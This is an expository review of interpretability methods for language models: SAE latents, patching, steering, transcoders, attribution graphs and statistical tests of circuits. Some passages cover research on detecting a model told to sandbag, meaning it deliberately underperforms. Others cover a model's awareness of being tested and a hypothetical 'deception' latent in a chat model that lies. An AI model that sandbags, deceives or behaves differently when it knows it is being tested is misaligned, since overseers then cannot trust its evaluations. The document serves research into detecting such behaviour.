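To reconstruct an activation of 100**v**, the two latents each need an activity of about 167. Each then contributes 50**v**, and their contributions of 159**u** and −159**u** cancel. If a researcher ablates the second latent, the reconstruction becomes 50**v** + 159**u**. The ablation removes half of the component along the dominant direction **v** and adds a much larger component along **u** that was not in the original activation.

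This suggests that the damage comes mainly from the broken cancellation. Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top latent's contribution perpendicular to **v**. In four of the most affected models, this did 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole contribution. The choice of **u** is also arbitrary, which explains why another seed produces different latents.

The model contains the dominant direction, and its output depends on that direction. But a latent such as $\mathbf{d}_1$ is a phantom feature if a researcher reports it as a concept, because its large ablation effect depends on how this particular SAE split activations among its latents. Such latents make up only about 1% of each dictionary, but they can take most of the top places in the ranking.

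The problem did not appear in every model. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction accounted for less of the variation, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents had counterparts. The result also depends on the reference value. When Delisle and Tan replaced each positive activity in GPT-2 with another positive value from the same latent, instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 had counterparts, but in Pythia-1.4B only 27.5% did.

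A simple remedy is to exclude from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This removed fewer than 4% of latents in the models tested, and 77.5 to 96% of the new top 50 had counterparts. The new latents were also more useful for steering. In a test on subject–verb agreement, the success rate of edits using five of the top 50 latents rose from zero to 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B, but to only 9.0% in GPT-2 and 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

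Researchers can also subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and restore it afterwards. This makes explained variance more informative too. An SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

### Interventions through an unused pathway

Steering and patching can mislead even when no such cancellation is involved. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an intervention can change the output as predicted by using a pathway that is normally inactive. They studied patches that copy only one direction, **v**, from the activation on input A into the activation on input B:

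$$\mathbf{h}_B^{\text{patched}}=\mathbf{h}_B+(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_A-\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Their simplest example resembles the three-number example from Lamsiyah and colleagues, in which patching changed the second number based on a difference in the first. A network copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units with the values (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so normally only the third unit carries the signal to the output.

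Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network stored *x* in that direction, although the third unit keeps its old value.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task with the "John and Mary" prompts. An earlier circuit analysis had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributed little. They nevertheless trained a direction in that block to change the model's answer, and then separated out the part that the block's output weights can read. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream. The score is the percentage fall in the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one:

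| Patched part | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its readable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the learned direction in the feed-forward block had a large effect, but patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that the output weights ignore also eliminated most of its effect. Neither happened in the residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues argue from further experiments that the model really uses the direction there.

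Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a correct representation can include such a direction. They show that the test can reject a correct answer by applying it to the third unit of the toy network. The unit's readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full change.

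That figure depends on the vector's length, which is about 0.45. The patching formula requires a vector of length one. Rescaling the vector to that length gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to widen the gap. The test still fails in this network because the misleading direction has the same readable part after rescaling, so it also gives 5. The network outputs a single number, so its output weights can read only one direction. GPT-2's block has up to 768 readable dimensions, so the comparison there can distinguish between directions.

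Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the learned direction in the feed-forward block changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a change in the model's preference is the better measure, because when several parts of the model contribute to an answer, one part can matter without reversing it. They also acknowledge that the roles of the units in the toy network are partly arbitrary, since a rotation of the hidden layer would exchange them.

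*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) suggests comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the rest of the activation, whether or not the direction's effect counts as an illusion. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. By this rule, the rest of GPT-2's feed-forward block would contribute about −55%, nearly cancelling the 46.7% from the learned direction. Reporting only the direction's effect would miss this opposing contribution.

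Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute much of the excess to the training objective, which often rewards a larger effect without limit. In a film-review task, a direction trained this way moved the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Changing only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the entire input, removed most of the excess across the models they tested. They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. By that standard, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has some excess, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole-activation patch.

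The same caution applies to SAE latents, because a latent can read one direction and write another. It might activate on information that later layers don't use, while steering with it adds a direction that would affect those layers but is rarely present in their input. Successful steering shows that the written direction can affect the output, but not that the model normally uses it to produce the behaviour.

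### Steering with random latents

A steered model may also change its behaviour simply because the added vector disturbs it. This is a serious possibility in the experiment described in the forum post *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.6% of 1,000 biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions correctly under normal instructions, and 15.6% when told to sandbag (deliberately do badly). The researchers tested whether steering with latents related to deception or to awareness of being tested would recover the hidden ability better than steering with random latents.

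In the post *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, one latent had the automatic label "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", a close description of sandbagging. A higher score after steering with this latent would not by itself confirm the label, because earlier work had shown that adding noise to a model's weights or activations can also recover abilities it was told to hide. The questions also have four options, so any disturbance that made the answers random would raise accuracy from 15.6% to about 25%. A reader therefore asked how much of the score a random vector at the same layer would recover.

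The issue also arises when AI companies test models before release. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes an assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic researchers found that latents related to evaluations became more active during the later stages of training. They then steered the model with those latents to study its awareness of being tested. If a model behaves worse after such steering, it may no longer recognise the test, or any edit of that size may make its behaviour worse. Steering with random latents from the same SAE estimates the second effect.

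The control is fair only if the random latents come from the same layer as the chosen latent and have the same vector length and choice of steering strengths. If the researchers try ten strengths for the chosen latent and report the best, they should do the same for each random one. They also need at least 19 random latents to reach a p-value of 0.05, by the same formula as for random networks.

The team with the "deception" latent could steer the chat model against latent 4,117, count how many lies turn into honest answers, and repeat this with random latents. If the random latents work equally well, the result is not evidence that the model uses whatever latent 4,117 represents to lie. If latent 4,117 works much better, its direction matters, but the label could still be wrong. For example, the latent might represent the wording of the instructions, and weakening it could make the model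 ignore the request to lie.

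## Can a circuit built from latents give the right output by the wrong route?

Steering can show that a latent affects the output, but a circuit is also a claim about the steps in between. Researchers trace those steps by approximating parts of the model with sparse substitutes and measuring how the latents influence one another. A substitute can match the model's output but compute it through different steps.

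### Tracing circuits through SAE latents

In the subject-verb agreement experiments, Marks and colleagues started from this gradient estimate of the indirect effect of each node, whether a latent or a reconstruction error:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a=a_{\text{clean}}}\cdot\,(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all nodes, but it assumes that the metric changes linearly with each node's value. Suppose the metric is $a^2$ and the node goes from 1 to 3. The true effect is 8, but the estimate is 4. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate for most nodes but too small in some early layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values, which gives an estimate of 8.4 in this example.

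The small circuits they examined closely had two pathways for sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have". One detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes the matching verb form. The other carries the subject's number past the intervening clause, using latents that detect where the clause begins and ends. Ablating only a few of the circuits' latents destroyed the model's subject-verb agreement, even with every error node intact, so these latents clearly matter. But the circuits also relied on error nodes in the residual stream, and the circuits don't explain what those nodes contribute.

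### What the error nodes contribute

A follow-up experiment on Gemma-2-2B tested this with similar sentences. The researchers set the residual-stream error nodes at the last word to their average values in all but the final two layers, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored selected latents to their values in the intact model.

They suspected that the errors were early stages of a single "plural subject" latent in layer 18, but restoring that latent alone did nothing. Restoring 25 latents in layer 18 raised faithfulness to about 0.6, and including layer 19 raised it to between 0.8 and 0.9. When they restored latents throughout layers 16 to 21, the top three were enough to undo the damage completely.

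On this task, the errors seem to matter largely because a narrow group of later latents depends on them. The experiment doesn't explain how the model computes those latents, because the restored values came from an intact run and already included whatever the errors contributed. The model may build some features gradually over several layers, which researchers call cross-layer superposition, and an SAE at one layer may miss the unfinished stages. The errors could also contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn. In either case, the circuit could be right about the late steps and leave the earlier ones unexplained.

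The same researchers found that averaging faithfulness is a problem because the score's denominator is close to zero when the model has no clear preference between the verb forms, which can make the score enormous. When they kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident, the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on roughly half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the others, so few prompts had a score near the average.

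### Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAEs also complicate circuit tracing because a non-linear feed-forward block sits between the latents of one layer and the next, so the effect of one latent on another depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this by reading the block's input and predicting its output through sparse latents. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders were at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that published comparisons of sparsity and fidelity disagree about the ranking.

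Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the cross-layer transcoder at Anthropic. Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. If $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ lists the latent activities at layer $\ell'$, the predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

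Ameisen and colleagues replaced every feed-forward block in an 18-layer model with a transcoder. With the largest transcoder, the model's most likely next token was the same as the original's on about half of the test prompts. To explain a particular prompt more exactly, they added the reconstruction errors back as fixed terms. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each word takes from earlier ones, and the scaling factors used to normalise activations. This "local replacement model" matches the original's output on that prompt exactly.

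The researchers added exactly the error needed to produce this match, so it is not evidence for the circuit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only for the given input, since the error terms are specific to that input.

Freezing these parts makes the remaining connections linear. The total input to a latent *t* is then a simple sum,

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

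where $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier latent and $w_{s\to t}$ the strength of its connection to *t*. Words and error nodes contribute similar terms. An attribution graph draws each term as an edge, and researchers remove the less influential nodes and edges until a person can read what is left.

### A transcoder that memorises

An SAE only has to describe an activation, but a transcoder replaces a calculation, and different calculations can give the same result. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that computes absolute values, using two neurons for each number in its input:

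$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, **p** = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra latent for that input, which contributes

$$\mathbf{p}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x}-b)$$

For example, suppose λ is 1 and *b* is 2. On **p**, the latent has an activity of 3 − 2 = 1 and writes the correct output by itself. The true solution uses three active latents here, so memorising **p** reduces the sparsity penalty. But if the first number in **p** falls to 0.9, the original layer outputs 0.9, 1 and 1 in the first three places, while this latent writes 0.9 in all three.

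The original layer does nothing special with **p**, so the memorised latent is a phantom feature. The reconstruction error on **p** can't reveal it, because the latent reproduces that output perfectly. The difference is in the derivatives, which measure how each output responds to a small change in each input. At **p**, each of the first three outputs of the original layer depends only on its own input, but the memorised latent makes each depend on all three:

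$$J_{\text{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{latent}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

These tables of derivatives are called Jacobians. Olah proposes fixing the problem by adding their squared difference, $\lVert J_{\text{layer}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$, to the training loss as a penalty. Here the penalty equals 6, one for each wrong entry. Computing full Jacobians would take too much compute in a large model, so Olah multiplies both by random vectors and compares the results. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised latent, but some other latents remained slightly distorted.

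Derivative matching has its own problems. A transcoder could match the derivatives using latents that have large weights but are barely active, and so incur almost no sparsity penalty. Superposition also creates small stray derivatives in a real model, which a good transcoder shouldn't copy. Olah calls the note very preliminary, and the experiment doesn't measure how often transcoders memorise text in this way.

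### A transcoder that skips a step

A single-layer transcoder predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so it can depart from the model's computation only within that layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent in the first layer can write directly to the tenth, bypassing steps the model computes in between. Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the sparsity penalty favours skipping these steps.

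The usual penalty depends on the combined length of the vectors a latent writes. If one latent writes a vector of length one to each of four layers, their combined length is √4 = 2. Four separate latents, each writing one of these vectors, would have a total of 4. A top-*k* transcoder counts only active latents, so a latent's extra vectors don't increase the count.

To test the argument, Lange and colleagues built a two-layer network that takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and decides whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. One neuron in the first layer computes

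$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1)$$

which is 1 when *a* is +1 and *b* is −1, and 0 otherwise. Three similar neurons, *f*, *g* and *h*, cover the other ways in which a pair can differ. The second layer then computes

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

Separate transcoders for the two layers recovered both steps. The cross-layer transcoder also reconstructed everything perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure it used no latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer formed a lookup table, four of which each activated for one of the four inputs with a positive answer. Cutting the connection between the layers destroys the real network's answer, but the cross-layer circuit contains no such connection.

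A lookup table is easy to learn when there are only 16 possible inputs, so Lange and colleagues also looked for signs of skipping in language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In graphs for dozens of prompts on Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the cross-layer transcoder's contributions came from the first two layers, while those of single-layer transcoders were spread fairly evenly.

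The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The single-layer graph combined latents for words about selling with more general latents for present-tense verbs. The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation and had no counterpart to the verb latents. The verb latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the latents affect more than one memorised text, but it doesn't show which graph is right about the licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the single-layer transcoders may have invented the intermediate step, and they describe the language-model evidence as preliminary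 in their ICML 2026 abstract.

One commenter on the forum version asked for inputs other than +1 and −1 on which the toy transcoder gave the wrong output, and said that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange and colleagues replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer on every input and still be different methods. Another commenter thought the licence example might show only that this transcoder had missed a latent.

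A third had tried penalising the vector for each layer separately, the remedy that Lange and colleagues considered most promising. On Qwen 3, this made little difference to how the active latents were spread over the layers. This informal result suggests that the discount for combined vectors may not be the main cause of the uneven spread.

Larger models don't always show the pattern seen in GPT-2 either. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base and let them distribute 360 active latents freely over 36 layers. The number of active latents per layer peaked at about 14 in the middle layers, where reconstruction was hardest. Layer 3 also had about 14, more than its difficulty would suggest, and the last layer averaged fewer than one, partly because earlier latents already reconstructed its output. Early latents therefore help reconstruct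 later layers in this model too, but most of the active latents are not in the early layers.

### How much of a graph is error?

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of an attribution graph its latents explain. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that travels only through latents.

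Suppose a word activates latent A, A activates latent B, and B promotes the answer. If each of the three links supplies 80% of the next node's input and errors supply the rest, completeness is 0.8. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because it counts only the influence that can be traced from the answer back to the word without reaching an error. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Single-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt.

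Part of that advantage may come from shorter paths. If a transcoder skipped latent B and connected A directly to the answer, the replacement score in the example would rise to 0.64, even if the real model needed B. A higher score therefore means that the graph has fewer gaps, but the graph may still take a different route from the model.

Zhuo and colleagues' best design scored an average of 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement over 100 prompts. Another design reconstructed the activations worst of the four they compared but came second on both scores, because it had more active latents and so more paths that avoided the errors.

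Completeness can also stay high after a transcoder stops fitting the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in a language model and traced the edited model with the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. The paper attributes the difference to error nodes absorbing what the transcoder could no longer represent.

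Errors can dominate on some prompts even when their average share is low. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

### Perturbing the original model

A better test of the route is to change a latent in the original model and compare the effects with those the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59, where the graph had one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicted. Adding 9 to itself would explain the final 8, since 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a number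 ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The test supports the separate pathways but not a precise account of the arithmetic.

For a broader check, they ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the changes in later latents. The rank correlation between the predicted influence and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. This is fairly strong agreement, but a rank correlation doesn't test whether the graph predicts the size of an effect. The calculation also ignored signs, so it doesn't show whether one latent excites or suppresses another.

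Ameisen and colleagues also compared whole activations, with less favourable results. They made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 0.36 even after the best rescaling, so most of the error probably came from direction. Agreement got much worse over further layers, particularly in the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but their agreement with the original model under perturbation was, if anything, slightly worse.

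*DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar check to the image generator FLUX.1. For each output it explains, it ablates the top 30 latents one at a time and compares the effects on the others with the graph's predictions. It ablates them in the original model because the graph's predictions would match the replacement model by definition.

The choice of perturbation can make a graph look more accurate. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of related latents together, tried several ranges of layers, and reported the range with the largest effect. These experiments can confirm that a group shifts the answer in the expected direction, but they don't test each edge.

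Changing only the start of a pathway can also miss a wrong step in the middle. Suppose the team studying the chat model weakens latent 4,117, "deception", and both the "denial" latent and the answer "No" become weaker. This fits the team's graph, in which deception promotes "No" through denial, but it would also happen if deception promoted "No" directly and denial were a side effect. The team should repeat the test while holding "denial" at its original value. If "No" still weakens just as much, the effect doesn't pass through "denial".

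A cross-layer graph could be wrong in the opposite way, connecting "deception" directly to "No" when the model uses "denial" in between. The graph would then have no "denial" node to hold fixed. Lange and colleagues recommend comparing the graph with one from single-layer transcoders, and cutting the interaction between layers in the original model to see whether the behaviour survives.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive latents by default, although a latent's inactivity can be part of the mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar people suppress "can't answer" latents. To explain why the model answers, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" latents would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

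Attention is a larger gap, because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns both when they build a graph and when they perturb the model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to latents active on the text after "(B)", but it didn't explain how the model had picked out 1945. That choice depended on the attention patterns, so the results of a perturbation with those patterns frozen could match the graph without testing the step that determined the answer.

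## Does a circuit beat random circuits and survive changes in the analysis?

Even when a circuit passes a perturbation test, the result can depend on the inputs, measure of influence and cut-off used to find the circuit. Researchers can check how much these choices matter by scoring random circuits in the same way and by repeating the search with something changed. They developed most of these tests for circuits of attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between words), feed-forward blocks and the edges between them, so some need adapting before they work on circuits of latents.

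### Tests of a finished circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Four came from trained models. Two of these, for indirect object identification and "greater-than", were in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The other two were in very small models. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The last two of the six came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into network weights, so the true circuits were known.

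To run a circuit alone, the researchers replaced the signals on the edges outside it. They mostly used signals from a similar input without the crucial information, such as the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973. For the induction circuit, they set the signals to zero.

The equivalence test compares the circuit's task score *s* with the whole model's on each example. If the two are equally good, each should outscore the other about half the time. The null hypothesis is

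$$H_0:\ \Big|\,P\big(s(C(x),y) > s(M(x),y)\big)-\tfrac12\,\Big| < \varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.1, the null hypothesis is that the circuit *C* outscores the model *M* on between 40% and 60% of examples. The test statistic is the distance between the observed share and one half. Because the null hypothesis describes a good circuit, a circuit passes when the test fails to reject it, and passing is easier with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

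The test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scored five points too high on half the examples and five too low on the rest would pass. A perfect copy of the model would fail if the formula were applied literally, because it always ties with the model and never outscores it. The researchers therefore counted the compiled circuits as passing without running the test.

The independence test looks at what remains after the circuit is removed. If the circuit does all the work, the remainder's score should tell us nothing about the model's score:

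$$H_0:\ s(\overline{C}(X),Y)\ \perp\ s(M(X),Y)$$

The statistic is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which measures any form of dependence, including non-linear. To get a p-value, the researchers shuffled the model's scores many times and counted how often the shuffled scores gave a larger value. A remainder that solved every example with the same score would still pass this test, because a constant is independent of everything, so researchers also need to check the remainder's accuracy.

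The minimality test asks whether each edge is needed. Removing an edge *e* changes the circuit's score by an average of

$$\delta(e,C)=\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(C(x),y)-s(C_{-e}(x),y)\,\big|$$

For comparison, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and measured the change. They repeated this between 1,000 and 10,000 times. The null hypothesis is that removing the original edge has a larger effect than removing the added one in more than 90% of comparisons. If this hypothesis is rejected for any edge, after correcting for the number of edges tested, that edge is considered unnecessary and the circuit fails the test.

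| Circuit | Equivalence: how often it outscored the model | Independence: p-value | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (both) | Identical outputs, passed | 1.00, passed | Passed |
| Induction | 3%, failed | 0.67, passed | Passed |
| Indirect object identification | 24%, failed | 0.01, failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | 7%, failed | Under 0.001, failed | Failed |
| Docstring | 10%, failed | 0.01, failed | Unclear |

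It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The paper's main results list it as minimal, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its edges stand out from the random ones. The induction circuit's independence result may partly reflect low statistical power, since its dataset has only 40 sequences.

A circuit that fails one of these tests can still be useful. Researchers could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with no loss of faithfulness. Such a circuit has too many parts, which is easier to fix than having the wrong ones.

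### Adapting the tests to latents

The equivalence and independence tests depend only on outputs, so researchers can apply them to circuits of latents once they decide how to handle the reconstruction errors. If the errors are added back as fixed terms, an attribution graph's replacement model matches the original on its prompt by construction, leaving no difference for the equivalence test to measure. In the independence test, a circuit that includes all the right latents may still fail because the errors left in the remainder carry enough information. Running the test with and without the errors would distinguish this failure from one caused by missing latents.

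The minimality test should draw its random path from latents that are active on the task's inputs. Only a small share of latents are active on any input, so a path drawn from the whole dictionary would usually do nothing, and almost any real edge would look necessary by comparison.

### Comparison with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also compared each natural circuit with 100 random ones. They built these from random paths between the input and the output, adding paths until the circuit had a chosen number of edges. If *F* is the average squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's, so that lower is better, the null hypothesis is

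$$H_0:\ P\big(F(M,C) < F(M,C^{\text{random}})\big) < 0.9$$

The statistic is the share of random circuits that the candidate beats. In a binomial test, rejecting the null hypothesis at the 5% level requires the candidate to beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits.

All four natural circuits beat random circuits. The circuits for indirect objects and greater-than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. The four circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even though they failed most of the stricter tests.

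Varying the size of the random circuits can make the comparison more informative. If the candidate circuit is the only way to do the task, a random circuit should match its performance only when it happens to contain the candidate. The researchers estimated how often random circuits of each size contained the candidate. The induction circuit fitted this prediction better than the docstring circuit, although the two had looked similar in the plain comparison.

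Removing the circuit gave less consistent results. In all four cases, it did more damage than removing the same number of edges from the rest of the model. But on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, it also did more damage than removing the entire model, which should be impossible if damage measures lost ability. This stopped happening when the researchers replaced the missing signals with zeros, so the original replacement values caused it. A large drop after ablation is therefore not enough to validate a circuit.

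*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random circuits of the same size, and each of the 75 beat all 100. The formula used earlier for random networks gives each circuit a p-value of 1/(100 + 1), or about 0.01, which is the smallest possible with 100 random circuits, however large the margin. Beating all 100 shows, at the 95% confidence level, only that a circuit beats at least about 97% of such random circuits (0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05). A p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 random circuits.

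The comparison also favors the real circuit because a search tries thousands of edges and keeps the ones that raise the score, while each random circuit is a single draw. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew their random edges without requiring them to connect, so many may not have led from the input to the output. Shi and colleagues used paths, which avoids that problem but not the advantage the real circuit gets from the search. A harder comparison would run the same search on a case that lacks the mechanism, as the dead-salmon argument recommends, and compare the best circuit from each search.

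When circuits are made of latents, a random circuit drawn from the whole dictionary would consist mostly of latents that are inactive on the task. A fair random circuit has the same number of latents in each layer as the real one, and its latents are about as active on the task.

### Repeating the search

A circuit can beat every random circuit and still change when the search is run again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced this instability from the effect of a single edge to the finished circuit. For an input *x*, a corrupted version *x′* and an edge *e*, they define the edge's importance as

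$$S(e,x,x')=Y\big(x,\,M_e(x')\big)-Y\big(x,\,M_e(x)\big)$$

where *Y* is the output metric on input *x* when the edge carries the signal in the second position. A search averages *S* over a dataset, then keeps the edges with the highest averages.

Most searches estimate *S* from gradients. To find out how much of the variation comes from this approximation, Méloux and colleagues also calculated *S* exactly, using causal mediation to change one edge at a time, for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. An edge's importance still varied from input to input, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. With the gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

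The exact result is a fact about the model, since the same edge matters more on some inputs than on others. The average can still be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent inputs has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But many edges near the cut-off have similar averages, so a small shift can change which ones stay. This variation affects an attribution graph more because the graph describes a single prompt, with no averaging across inputs.

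To measure the effect on finished circuits, the researchers compared their edge sets with the Jaccard index:

$$J=\frac{\text{edges in both circuits}}{\text{edges in either circuit}}$$

They made 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling, which draws examples from the original data with replacement, and ran the search on each. They also tried freshly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The error in the table is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model give different outputs. The averages cover GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

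| What changed | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The errors in the last two rows are not comparable, because the paraphrase experiment left out subject-verb agreement, on which the Llama circuits had errors of about 0.75. On the tasks that both experiments covered, the errors were nearly equal. Resampling the old data also disturbed the circuits more than generating new data did, which is odd because new data contains sampling noise too. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample omits about 37% of the original examples and repeats some of the rest.

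Some of the least stable circuits also matched the model poorly. On indirect objects, the Llama circuits had a bootstrap overlap of 0.34 to 0.39 and disagreed with the model on about two thirds of the inputs, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work. The greater-than circuits are better evidence because their overlap was similarly low, at 0.33 to 0.42, but their error was only 0.21.

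Changing the settings could alter a circuit almost completely. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the greater-than task, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10. Their overlap was 0.086, or three shared edges. Their errors were 0.19 and 0.20, so a researcher comparing only errors would have no reason to prefer either circuit.

The changes stayed within a small part of the network, though. Across 330 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small, the searches together selected only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges, and the most frequent edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits. The search is much better at locating the relevant region than at choosing edges within it.

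Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets that standard, with every sample giving the same circuit.

The search method also matters. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran six methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using software from their company, Lexsi Labs. One method's circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two measures of faithfulness, but its 15 highest-ranked components included none of the 15 attention heads in the published circuit. Twelve of those components were feed-forward blocks, which the published list leaves out, so the two lists disagree partly because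 they cover different kinds of components. Another method's circuit scored 1.00 when the signals outside it were replaced with signals from corrupted inputs and 0.22 when they were set to zero.

Researchers can repeat a search for latents in the same ways if they keep the dictionary fixed. If they also retrain the dictionary, they first have to match the new latents to the old ones.

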